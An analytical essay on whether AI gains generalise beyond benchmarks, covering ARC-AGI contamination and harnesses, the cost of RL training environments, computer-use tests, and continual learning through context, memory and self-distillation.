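ARC Prize (2025) found a sign of such practice while testing Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI. The model receives the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but it couldn't tell whether Google had included the material on purpose, and was "not precisely sure how much" it had helped.

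The third version makes practice less useful because only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are harder and work differently. ARC Prize also tested how much people can help a model by designing its harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. Researchers built harnesses for three public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

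The experiment is better evidence that help designed for some games carries over unpredictably to others than that it does not carry over, as ARC Prize concludes. Neither of the two games tested was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the first result is a large gain on a game they had not seen.

### Forgetting between moves

A model's score on a level of ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves it needs:

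level score = (moves a good human player needed / moves the model needed)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. A low score can therefore mean that a model uses too many moves or that it cannot play at all.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, although it had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the software ARC Prize used to run the test. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. In long games, the model also lost access to its earliest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material when its context filled up. This raised the score on the public games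 from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Chollet accepted the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses made for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes scores from its standard harness and from one that uses each provider's own memory features. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with those Faisal (2026) gives in *ARC Prize 2026*.

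| Model | Standard harness | Highest published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote itself compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. With OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The 55 games cost about $18,800, or $342 each, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

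These scores might also come from practice. OpenAI had almost six months between the benchmark's release and GPT-6 Astra's, which is plenty of time to build thousands of imitation games, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did. But the private games work differently from the public ones, so practice on imitations would help only if it taught the model something about how to learn an unfamiliar game. Supporters of varied training expect it to teach this. Chollet could still object that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a model makes in the test, whereas his definition of intelligence also counts the knowledge and practice it had beforehand.

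Results from smaller models are better evidence of how far skill at one format transfers to another. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 5.8% and 2.6%. ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring exaggerates the drop, and the harness may account for some of it. Even so, a model can evidently become good at grid puzzles without becoming good at exploring a game.

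A weaker model can do much better when people design the procedure it follows. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that runs an open model without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then save the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts in files. The entry scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices working together. People made those choices for this benchmark, so the score reflects their understanding of it as well as the model's ability.

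ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra a general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It is preparing a fourth version for early 2027, which Faisal reports will test whether AI can produce new ideas. Chollet has said that general AI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize expects to find more such tasks, which by that standard supports the sceptics. But each version has lasted less time than the one before: about five years for the first, little more than a year for the second and about six months for the third. Labs also put more effort into these tests than they used to, so the trend doesn't prove that models adapt more easily, but it does mean that a newly discovered weakness is no longer good evidence of a lasting one.

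### Problems without a known answer

Contamination is impossible if nobody knows the answer when the model is trained. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that scored 7.8% on the puzzle games, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s.

The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines, such as the corners and edges of a cube. The borders of the cube's six faces form six loops, and every edge lies on exactly two of them. The conjecture is that every network has a collection of loops with this property, unless it contains a line whose removal would cut one part off from another. For networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, the borders of the regions between the lines provide the loops. Other networks may have no such regions, and for decades nobody could prove that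 the loops always exist.

Later in the year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, though those problems have known answers.

The proofs rule out the idea that models can only repeat solutions from their training data. They are weaker evidence against the whack-a-mole objection, because a computer can check every step of a proof. A sceptic can accept the proofs and still argue that developers would have to build the same ability again for law or management.

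Forecasting covers a wider range of subjects. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. No model could have read the answers beforehand, and the same systems had to answer questions on every subject that came up. This is some of the best evidence that gains spread beyond the benchmarks. However, the questions have clear answers that arrive within months, so developers can train a model on thousands of past questions.

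METR's November 2026 report found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Because the tasks were new, the models couldn't have achieved this by learning solutions to METR's older ones. The new tasks also have checkable answers, but METR found that models were improving at work that is hard to score as well.

The gains that hold up best outside the benchmarks are therefore mostly in work where somebody can check the result. Evidence from other work is scarcer and less favourable. It includes the maintainers' reviews and Epoch AI's trial of leading models on its own staff's work.

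### What customers pay for

Revenue is another check on the benchmarks, because customers have little reason to keep paying for a model that scores well but doesn't help them. In December 2025, Patel cited AI labs' revenue as evidence that models were far less capable than their scores suggested. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the labs were earning a tiny fraction of that. He rejected the common explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology. He argued that an AI worker as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and would carry none of the usual risks of a bad hire.

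Revenue has grown quickly since then. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue had reached $100 billion by July. This growth is strong evidence that some customers find the gains useful.

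But $100 billion is at most 1% of tens of trillions, so the gap in Patel's comparison is still very large. The gap in work done is smaller than the gap in money, because AI is often much cheaper than the labour it replaces. If AI does the same work for a tenth of the wage, $100 billion of AI does work that would have cost $1 trillion. Nobody has a reliable figure for that discount, and some of the spending is on experiments that replace no labour.

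Companies' results have changed less than the labs' revenue. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The survey didn't measure the size of the effect, so one explanation for the gap is that companies that already benefited now use AI much more. Another is that many customers don't yet earn back what they spend on AI. The first explanation fits models that are very good at a few kinds of work, such as programming. If models could already do most office work as well as an employee, many more companies should have reported an effect on profit by now.

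### How the forecasts turned out

*A Bear Case* (2025), a widely discussed forum post, made more detailed forecasts than the StarCraft writer's claim that language models had no new ideas, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

One forecaster expected reinforcement learning to turn language models into reliable tools for fixed tasks and environments, but thought they would "reliably fall flat on their faces" anywhere else. This strong claim was wrong. The best models have not seen the private ARC-AGI-3 games before, yet they work out the rules and win. Results from Pandya and colleagues fit the forecast better. The models they trained in artificial copies of websites improved only a little on live ones, though those models were small.

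The author also predicted that reports of AI systems making discoveries by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. This too was wrong for mathematics. The author did write that the other predictions might no longer hold if mathematics was "solved". AI's series of famous proofs does not amount to solving mathematics, but it comes much closer than the author expected. The author was too optimistic about AI on one point, mostly expecting models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but it took until 2026.

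ARC Prize made a similar mistake about how efficiently AI systems would play the games in ARC-AGI-3. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. Before the release, ARC Prize expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more moves than people do.

*A Bear Case* predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond work that is easy to check. This is its most important forecast for the whack-a-mole objection, and it is still unresolved. Amodei's account of what he saw at Anthropic and METR's results on tasks that are hard to score count against it, while Redwood Research's finding that models' judgement improves slowly supports it. In a proper test, experienced people would review work without knowing who did it, as the maintainers did with code, but in jobs such as editing or management,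 where no program can grade the result.

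## How many skills there are, what they cost and which cannot be rehearsed

Benchmarks also leave out most of the work people do. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write training and test material for AI labs, compared 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US government's list of occupations and their tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 job tasks, or about 5%. A task counts as covered if an AI judge matched it with at least five test questions. The company estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

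Mercor sells the tests and training material that would fill these gaps, so it gains if labs believe the gaps are large. It acknowledges several choices that lower the figure. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, it left out those that leading models have nearly mastered, and it limited how many could come from any one field. O*NET also includes physical jobs, which a language model can't do without a robot. Models may already be good at many of the other 17,873 tasks, but outsiders have few public tests to check this.

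The O*NET list also helps test the claim that there are too many skills to fix, because we can multiply the number of entries by the price of fixing each one.

### What labs pay

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly put the price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. One interviewee had seen prices of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack, fifteen times the price of a simple website copy. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power to practise on each task, which is more than most tasks cost, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

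The market has grown quickly. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, and by January 2026 SemiAnalysis knew of more than 35 companies that built them. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models that other products run on. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that by the end of October Mercor was taking in $3 billion a year. Some of Mercor's revenue is for testing models and grading their answers, so it overstates spending on practice tasks.

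### The bill for every job

Suppose that each job task on the O*NET list needs 100 training tasks, and that each training task takes $1,000 and a week of an engineer's time. The table shows the total, first for the job tasks as listed and then if each had a thousand local variants that also needed 100 training tasks each. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the real number of training tasks or variants.

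| | General skills only | With 1,000 local variants of each |
|---|---|---|
| Job tasks | 18,797 | 18.8 million |
| Training tasks | 1.9 million | 1.9 billion |
| Price of the tasks | $1.9 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Computing power for practice | $4.5 billion | $4.5 trillion |
| Engineers' time | 36,000 years | 36 million years |

The general skills would cost $6.4 billion, including computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. A thousand faithful copies of complex products would add only $300 million. The estimate's figure of $1,000 for an engineer's week is probably too low. At $4,000 a week, the tasks would cost $7.5 billion instead of $1.9 billion.

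A hundred training tasks per job task may also be too few. SemiAnalysis reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks. If each of O*NET's 923 occupations needed that many, the total cost, including computing power, would be about $77 billion, or four years of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing. Several labs together could pay that over a few years. Many occupations also share tasks, such as writing reports and drawing up schedules, so counting each occupation's tasks separately overstates the number of skills.

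Finding enough good builders might be harder than finding the money. By the original estimate, an industry that wanted to finish in three years would need 12,000 engineers. Barber and Denain's interviewees said experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is the main obstacle to growth. Automating production would help only if the checking could be automated too. Even so, the number of general skills is not a convincing reason to think that fixes must fail.

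Local skills are different because few customers share the cost. An average O*NET occupation has about 20 tasks, so 100 training tasks for each of them would cost $2 million. For a job that a million people do the same way, that is $2 a person. If only the biologist in Patel's story does it that way, the same money would pay her an $80,000 salary for 25 years. Her lab's procedures would also change in that time. If half of all local variants changed every year, as half of XCON's rules did, keeping up with them would cost $940 billion a year, not counting computing power.

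The trillion-dollar figures are based on the assumption that a model which has learned a job in general still needs 100 training tasks to learn how each workplace does it. If it needed only one task per workplace, the tasks for all 18.8 million variants would cost $19 billion. If it could learn each workplace's methods from written instructions and a few examples, the cost would be almost nothing. The objection therefore depends on how much local knowledge a model can pick up without training, and on how often that knowledge changes.

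Some companies now pay for local training, which is better evidence for Patel's view than the labs' purchases of common tools. Mercor builds tests from a client's own workflows and offers to train open models on them. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that an agent "fails in production" unless it knows both how to do a task and how a specific company does it. Foody runs Mercor and was announcing that investors had valued it at $20 billion, so he has reason to emphasise this need. Only about $55 million of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers other than the model makers. But a bank with thousands of people in the same job might find $2 million a good price, even though no AI lab would pay it for the bank.

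### Checking a result is not enough

Spending more on training helps only with skills that can be practiced. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that reinforcement learning needs results that can be checked and work that is "grindable", meaning that a lab can rerun it many times from the same starting point. A coding task is grindable because a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of the project, which makes their attempts comparable.

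An election has a clear result, but nobody can rerun it. Suppose that attacking an opponent early raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If a lab could hold the same election 2,000 times with the attack and 2,000 times without it, the difference would almost certainly show. The United States elects a president every four years, so 4,000 results would take 16,000 years, and the candidates, voters and issues would be different each time.

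Lawsuits and new businesses have the same problem, and their results can take years. Patel also mentions trading, which can be partly rehearsed. A lab can replay old prices as often as it likes, but those prices don't react to the model's trades as a real market would, and other traders change their strategies over time.

Predicting such events is easier to practise than influencing them. A forecast about an old election doesn't change who won, so a model can practise on past events, which may help explain why AI systems have caught up with professional forecasters. A model could use the same skill to estimate which lawsuits are worth bringing. But the record of a past case contains only what the lawyers did, so a model can't use it to check whether a different strategy would have worked better.

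### Does computer use still lag?

Patel developed his argument to explain why AI was improving more slowly at operating websites and desktop programs than at coding. Success at these tasks is usually easy to check, since an online order either went through or did not. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Labs therefore have to train agents on copies, which Patel thought took too much human work to build. He expected rapid progress once AI systems could write accurate copies themselves. He also gave other reasons for the slow pace, including that pretraining data contains less high-quality visual material and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

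Models no longer lag behind people on short tasks. The tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark take a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August on the revised version, and gentic.news reports a human score of 72.4%.

AI agents find longer work much harder. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes the job halfway through. The best model in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, although it had scored 83.5% on a set of shorter tasks.

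The scoring is strict, because a task has 27 checkpoints on average and the agent has to pass them all. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently, would complete only 44% of such tasks. A second score gives partial credit, and Opus 4.8 got 54.8% on it. Both scores had risen by late November, according to Steel.dev, which tracks published results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32.0% of the tasks, and several models had partial scores of around 70% or more. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%, but it had changed some of the tasks and the grading.

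Tests of office work show faster progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 41.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional jobs with many steps. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the model's successor scored 5.2 points higher in November at less than a third of the cost. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the best score on a business automation test was 53.9% in a comparison Anthropic published that month.

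Computer use still lags behind coding, but it is catching up. The best models complete about a third of desktop jobs that take a person an hour or two, while METR found that they complete half of its tasks, mostly in software, at lengths of up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in scoring and in how many steps they allow, but the gap is large.

Patel's explanation fits the timing. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years rebuilding hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", but it also credits better pretraining, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from practising on copied applications.

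His explanation works less well for the failures that remain. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents were good at individual actions on the screen. They failed because they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed a message that arrived while they were working, or guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. Copies of more websites would give agents more places to practise avoiding these failures, but they can also practise avoiding most of them in coding projects, which labs have never had trouble rerunning.

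### Work without a record

A lab that wants to build practice tasks first needs to know what the work consists of, but Reed argues that no usable record of the steps exists for most work. He asks how far AI would have got with coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making up for the missing material, and he thinks most other kinds of work are in this position now.

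Programmers leave an unusually good record of their work. They publish a description of a problem, the change that solved it and often the tests that confirm it, which are the parts of a training task. SemiAnalysis describes a project, SWE-rebench, that used software to turn 450,000 such changes into 21,336 working tasks. Private code is valuable for the same reason, and SemiAnalysis believes that some buyers acquire failed startups just for their code.

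*OSWorld 2.0* had much less material to draw on. Companies rarely publish complete workflows, which often contain sensitive data or depend on private tools. About 90% of the benchmark's tasks came from a small trained team that learned each field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. Interviews with people who do the work produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely. Questionnaires produced few usable tasks. A language model could propose tasks quickly, but many had unrealistic files, strung together unrelated steps or were easy to cheat on.

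But Reed's claim is too strong for office work, much of which leaves private records. A law firm has drafts, emails and case files, and an investor has years of correspondence with founders. A lab could buy access to these, as it buys private code, if client confidentiality allowed it. A company could also start recording work that leaves no trace today, such as sales meetings. Money is useless only where the information does not exist yet, as in Reed's example of a product not yet on sale.

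### Simulators, customers and transfer

One reply is that labs could simulate the people as well as the software. *OSWorld 2.0* does this in a small way, using a model to stand in for the user and answer the agent's questions from a short list of facts. Patel suggests a more ambitious version, which he calls dreaming, where a model builds a simulation of its own work and practises in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, learned Atari games this way. After two hours of real play, it could probably beat a person with the same amount of practice, because it had simulated dozens of games for every real step.

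Patel considers dreaming speculative, since the world is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. Reed gives the example of the board game Twilight Imperium, which he rarely plays. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his plans are useless about five minutes into a twelve-hour game because the other players do things he had not imagined. A model practising against jurors it invented would have the same problem. It could learn court procedure, which is written down, but what it learned about persuading jurors would only be as good as its guesses about them.

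Customers could supply the real results that simulators lack. A lab whose model worked on 10,000 lawsuits would learn how they all ended. If the model had chosen at random between two approaches, such as offering to settle early or late, the lab could easily detect a difference of five percentage points in their success rates. After waiting years for the results, it would know which approach works better on average, but not which would have been right for a particular client. Clients might also object to the experiment.

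This works best where the same small decision recurs constantly and the result is immediate. For example, the programming tool Cursor has a model that suggests edits, learns from which ones programmers accept, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Owners of other products can cooperate with a lab or refuse. Barber and Denain mention that OpenAI has partnered with the shopping company Shopify and the payment company Stripe, but that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

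According to Patel, the labs mainly hope that models trained on work that can be rerun will also get better at work that can't. Patel calls this an open question, but he sees a hint against it in his interview with Amodei, who said that models can get worse when a session is longer than those they trained on. Patel infers that practice on short jobs may not prepare a model for long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle at once, a limit that developers can raise by training on longer sessions.

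Most jobs also need less of this transfer than Patel's examples do. He asks what training could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, but few people's work depends on winning one unrepeatable contest. O*NET's tasks for lawyers include drafting contracts, interpreting laws, predicting how a case will end and presenting evidence in court. A lab can let a model practice the first three repeatedly, and a model that did them well would do much of a lawyer's work. Deciding whether to take a weak case to trial is harder to teach this way. Human lawyers can't rerun their cases either, but they get better at such decisions after far fewer cases than a model would need.

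## Learning on the job as an alternative to fixes

If a model could learn from as few cases as a lawyer does, developers would need few targeted fixes. A lab could teach it the common skills once, and each workplace could teach it the rest. Supporters and critics of today's training agree on that, but they disagree about whether a model can learn a job from the text it is given or has to change its weights as it works.

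### Learning within a session

Labs normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, the software is looking up information from earlier chats that it stored in a separate database. Otherwise the model learns only from its context, meaning the instructions, documents and exchanges it can read in the current session.

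Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in a 2025 reply to Patel that better use of context will be enough for most purposes. He saw learning on the job as a problem of building good systems around models. He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context for their job into a form a model can easily read. A model estimated that everything on his blog came to only 500,000 tokens, which already fitted into the context windows of some models. Lambert compared demanding human-like learning from AI to demanding that an aeroplane imitate a bird. He expected learning in context to feel like rapid adaptation by about 2027, though he acknowledged that it might not be enough for superintelligence.

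*Prosaic Continual Learning* lists the components of such a system: long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* applies the idea to Patel's own complaints. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became useful only after he had rewritten several paragraphs, and it lost that feel for his style when the session ended. The proposed solution is to save the rewrites and show them to the model next time. Patel also complained that Claude Code undid a hard-won optimisation because a summary had omitted the reason for it. A comment in the code might have prevented that.

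Some of the best evidence for this approach is GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3, where the model learned unfamiliar games using its own notes, without any change to its weights. But the rules of those games are compact, while workplace knowledge is more scattered, and models did badly on it in early 2026. *CL-bench* (2026) tested whether models could learn new knowledge from supplied material and apply it, and the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses material such as messy group chats, the best score was 19.3%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

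The more recent *Experience Rot* (2026) tested what happens when a workplace changes. Agents had to do a task that depended on an earlier one. They succeeded 3–10% of the time without a record of the earlier task, and 97–100% of the time with a valid record in the conversation. But if the tool they were using had changed in the meantime, success fell to 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The agents carried over the right content, such as who was taking part, but kept using the tool in the old way. Keeping notes didn't solve the problem, since 60–73% of the memory files recorded the outdated usage.

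An employee who has done something ten times usually notices when it stops working, though people can cling to old procedures too. Learning in context therefore needs a way to discard experience as well as store it. The storage method also matters. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested several memory systems on a small model. On websites, distilling past work into strategies could beat retrieving similar past tasks, but several of these systems did worse than simple retrieval when the agent had to use other tools.

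### What a long memory costs

Patel accepts that models learn efficiently within a session. His objection in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is that they store what they learn in a form that takes up far too much memory. While a model reads, it keeps intermediate results for every token so that it can refer back to them. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, these come to 320 kilobytes per token. During training, the same model took in 15 trillion tokens and stored what it learned in 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

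70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The difference is a factor of about 35 million. Suppose a new employee reads and hears 50,000 tokens of language a day. After six months, or 125 working days, a model with Llama's design would need about 2 terabytes to hold all of it, around fifteen times the size of the model. It would need that much for each employee it replaced. Patel thinks humans learn by compression, keeping a few intuitions from a day's work and forgetting the exact words. He suspects this forgetting helps them generalise.

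The factor of 35 million measures how much space the stored results take up, and it greatly exaggerates how much more a model learns in context. The model computes those results from the text and its weights, so they cannot contain more new information than the text does. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a token carries at most 17 bits. The software can also save the text in little space and load only the relevant parts later. Patel's figures are a good argument against keeping six months of work in context, but not against using notes and retrieval.

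Patel objects that relying on notes is like teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written instructions to the next student, who has never played either. However good the instructions became, nobody would learn to play. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* answers that a model can do things with notes that a student can't, such as writing programs and tools for its successors to use. That helps when a program can do the work, but it helps less with an editor's taste, which is hard to put into instructions or code.

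### Can a model learn a new subject from a textbook?

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) uses the term "real" continual learning only for algorithms that permanently change a system's weights so that it performs better in future. He argues that a model with frozen weights can't reproduce what such an algorithm achieves over millions of updates, even if the model was trained on records of the process.

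Byrnes illustrates the limit with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. They then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context and ask hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail because it chooses each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on the ones before it. Within those layers, it would have to understand matrices and how to multiply them before it could understand eigenvectors. It then starts again for the next token with the same weights, so the textbooks are as unintelligible as before. A student could learn from the same books over weeks because her brain would change as she read.

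In the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, one reader replied that the model does not have to do everything in one pass. It can work out what a matrix does, write itself an explanation, and use it when it gets to eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answered that these notes only add to the textbook, and that no textbook could explain the subject to such a model within a single pass.

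Nobody in the discussion knew of an actual experiment, and the reader conceded that the models of the time would fail. But the number of layers alone doesn't settle the question, because reasoning models already write down intermediate results to solve problems that take far more steps than they have layers. It is uncertain whether a model can do the same with many new concepts that depend on one another. The mathematical proofs from later in 2026 required very long chains of reasoning, but they don't test Byrnes's prediction, since the models had trained on the relevant fields.

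### Why weights learn slowly

Changing the weights would avoid the memory problem, but ordinary training needs many examples. A single example doesn't show which details matter. If a manager crosses out a figure in a report, the correction may apply only to that figure, to that client or to everything from the same source. A large update would fit that case but disrupt the many other abilities that depend on the same weights. Developers therefore make small updates and average over many examples.

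Even small updates can cause forgetting. For example, training a model on mathematics lowered its science score. If a model updated its weights every week, learning each new job could erode what it had learned on the previous one.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder it is for a model to learn facts into its weights than to read them. They used about 200,000 tokens of encyclopedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which a 7-billion-weight Qwen model had not seen. The indirect questions in the table, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depend on the new facts without asking for them outright.

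| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

The model could use an article immediately after reading it, but learned little when trained to predict the same text. Training on questions and answers worked much better, but took about five times as much text as the original articles.

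### Self-distillation step by step

On-policy self-distillation uses a model's ability to learn in context to train its weights. Patel hopes to apply it to a session at work:

1. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the session in its context. Another copy, the student, sees only a new task.
2. The student attempts the task.
3. For each token in that attempt, the teacher computes which tokens it would have considered likely at that point, given what it knows from the session.
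4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. The training minimises

Σ over tokens *t* of *D*(teacher's probabilities given task, session and attempt so far; student's probabilities given task and attempt so far)

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the biologist has spent a session correcting the model's labels. On a new slide, the student gives "macrophage" a probability of 70% and the teacher gives it 20%. The update then makes the student less likely to write "macrophage" for a dot like this one. If it works, the student eventually behaves as if it had read the corrections.

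*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method relies on a model with extra information often being able to judge an answer better than it can produce one. Patel sees two advantages over RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR): nobody has to build a grader, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt.

Shenfeld and colleagues' results are encouraging. They trained one model on tool use, science and medicine in turn, and it learned each skill while keeping the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once training moved to the next. They attribute the difference partly to how close the teacher is to the original model. On tool use, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities, a fine-tuned model was almost twice as far from the original as the teacher was.

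But this training did not take place on the job. For the skills, the teacher received an expert's answer to the question the student was attempting. With that help it solved every tool-use problem, compared with 42% without it. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. The training took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and a model with 3 billion weights was too weak at learning in context to teach itself well. The method beat fine-tuning by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion, which suggests that it may suit the largest models best.

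### When the teacher knows too much

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that self-distillation made reasoning models worse at mathematics. They trained five models using a teacher that had been given full solutions, and all five then scored lower on contest problems. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the least affected model's score fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

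They ran several comparisons to find the cause. A larger teacher raised the smallest model's score to 39.2% when it worked without the solutions, but lowered it to 35.0% when it had them. Giving the teacher only the final answer hurt performance less than giving it the whole solution. The losses appeared mainly when the models could reason at length. With short limits, the trained models did about as well as before or better.

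Kaur and colleagues think the teacher discouraged the student from expressing doubt. A model working on a hard problem often writes words like "wait" or "maybe" before it checks a step or tries another approach. A teacher that already has the solution doesn't need to hesitate, so it gives those words lower scores, and the student learns to check its work less. Their trained models did produce fewer such words.

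This could be a problem for Patel's proposal. A teacher that has spent a week in an office knows where every file is, and a student trained to copy its confidence might not search for files in a different office, even though it needs to. But the effect depends on the task and on what the teacher sees. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on data without worked reasoning, self-distillation raised its score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 23.5%.

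### Learning from customers

The programming tool Cursor already updates the weights of released models from users' reactions, though it uses reinforcement learning instead of self-distillation. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the model that suggests edits learned when to stay silent. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is

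0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

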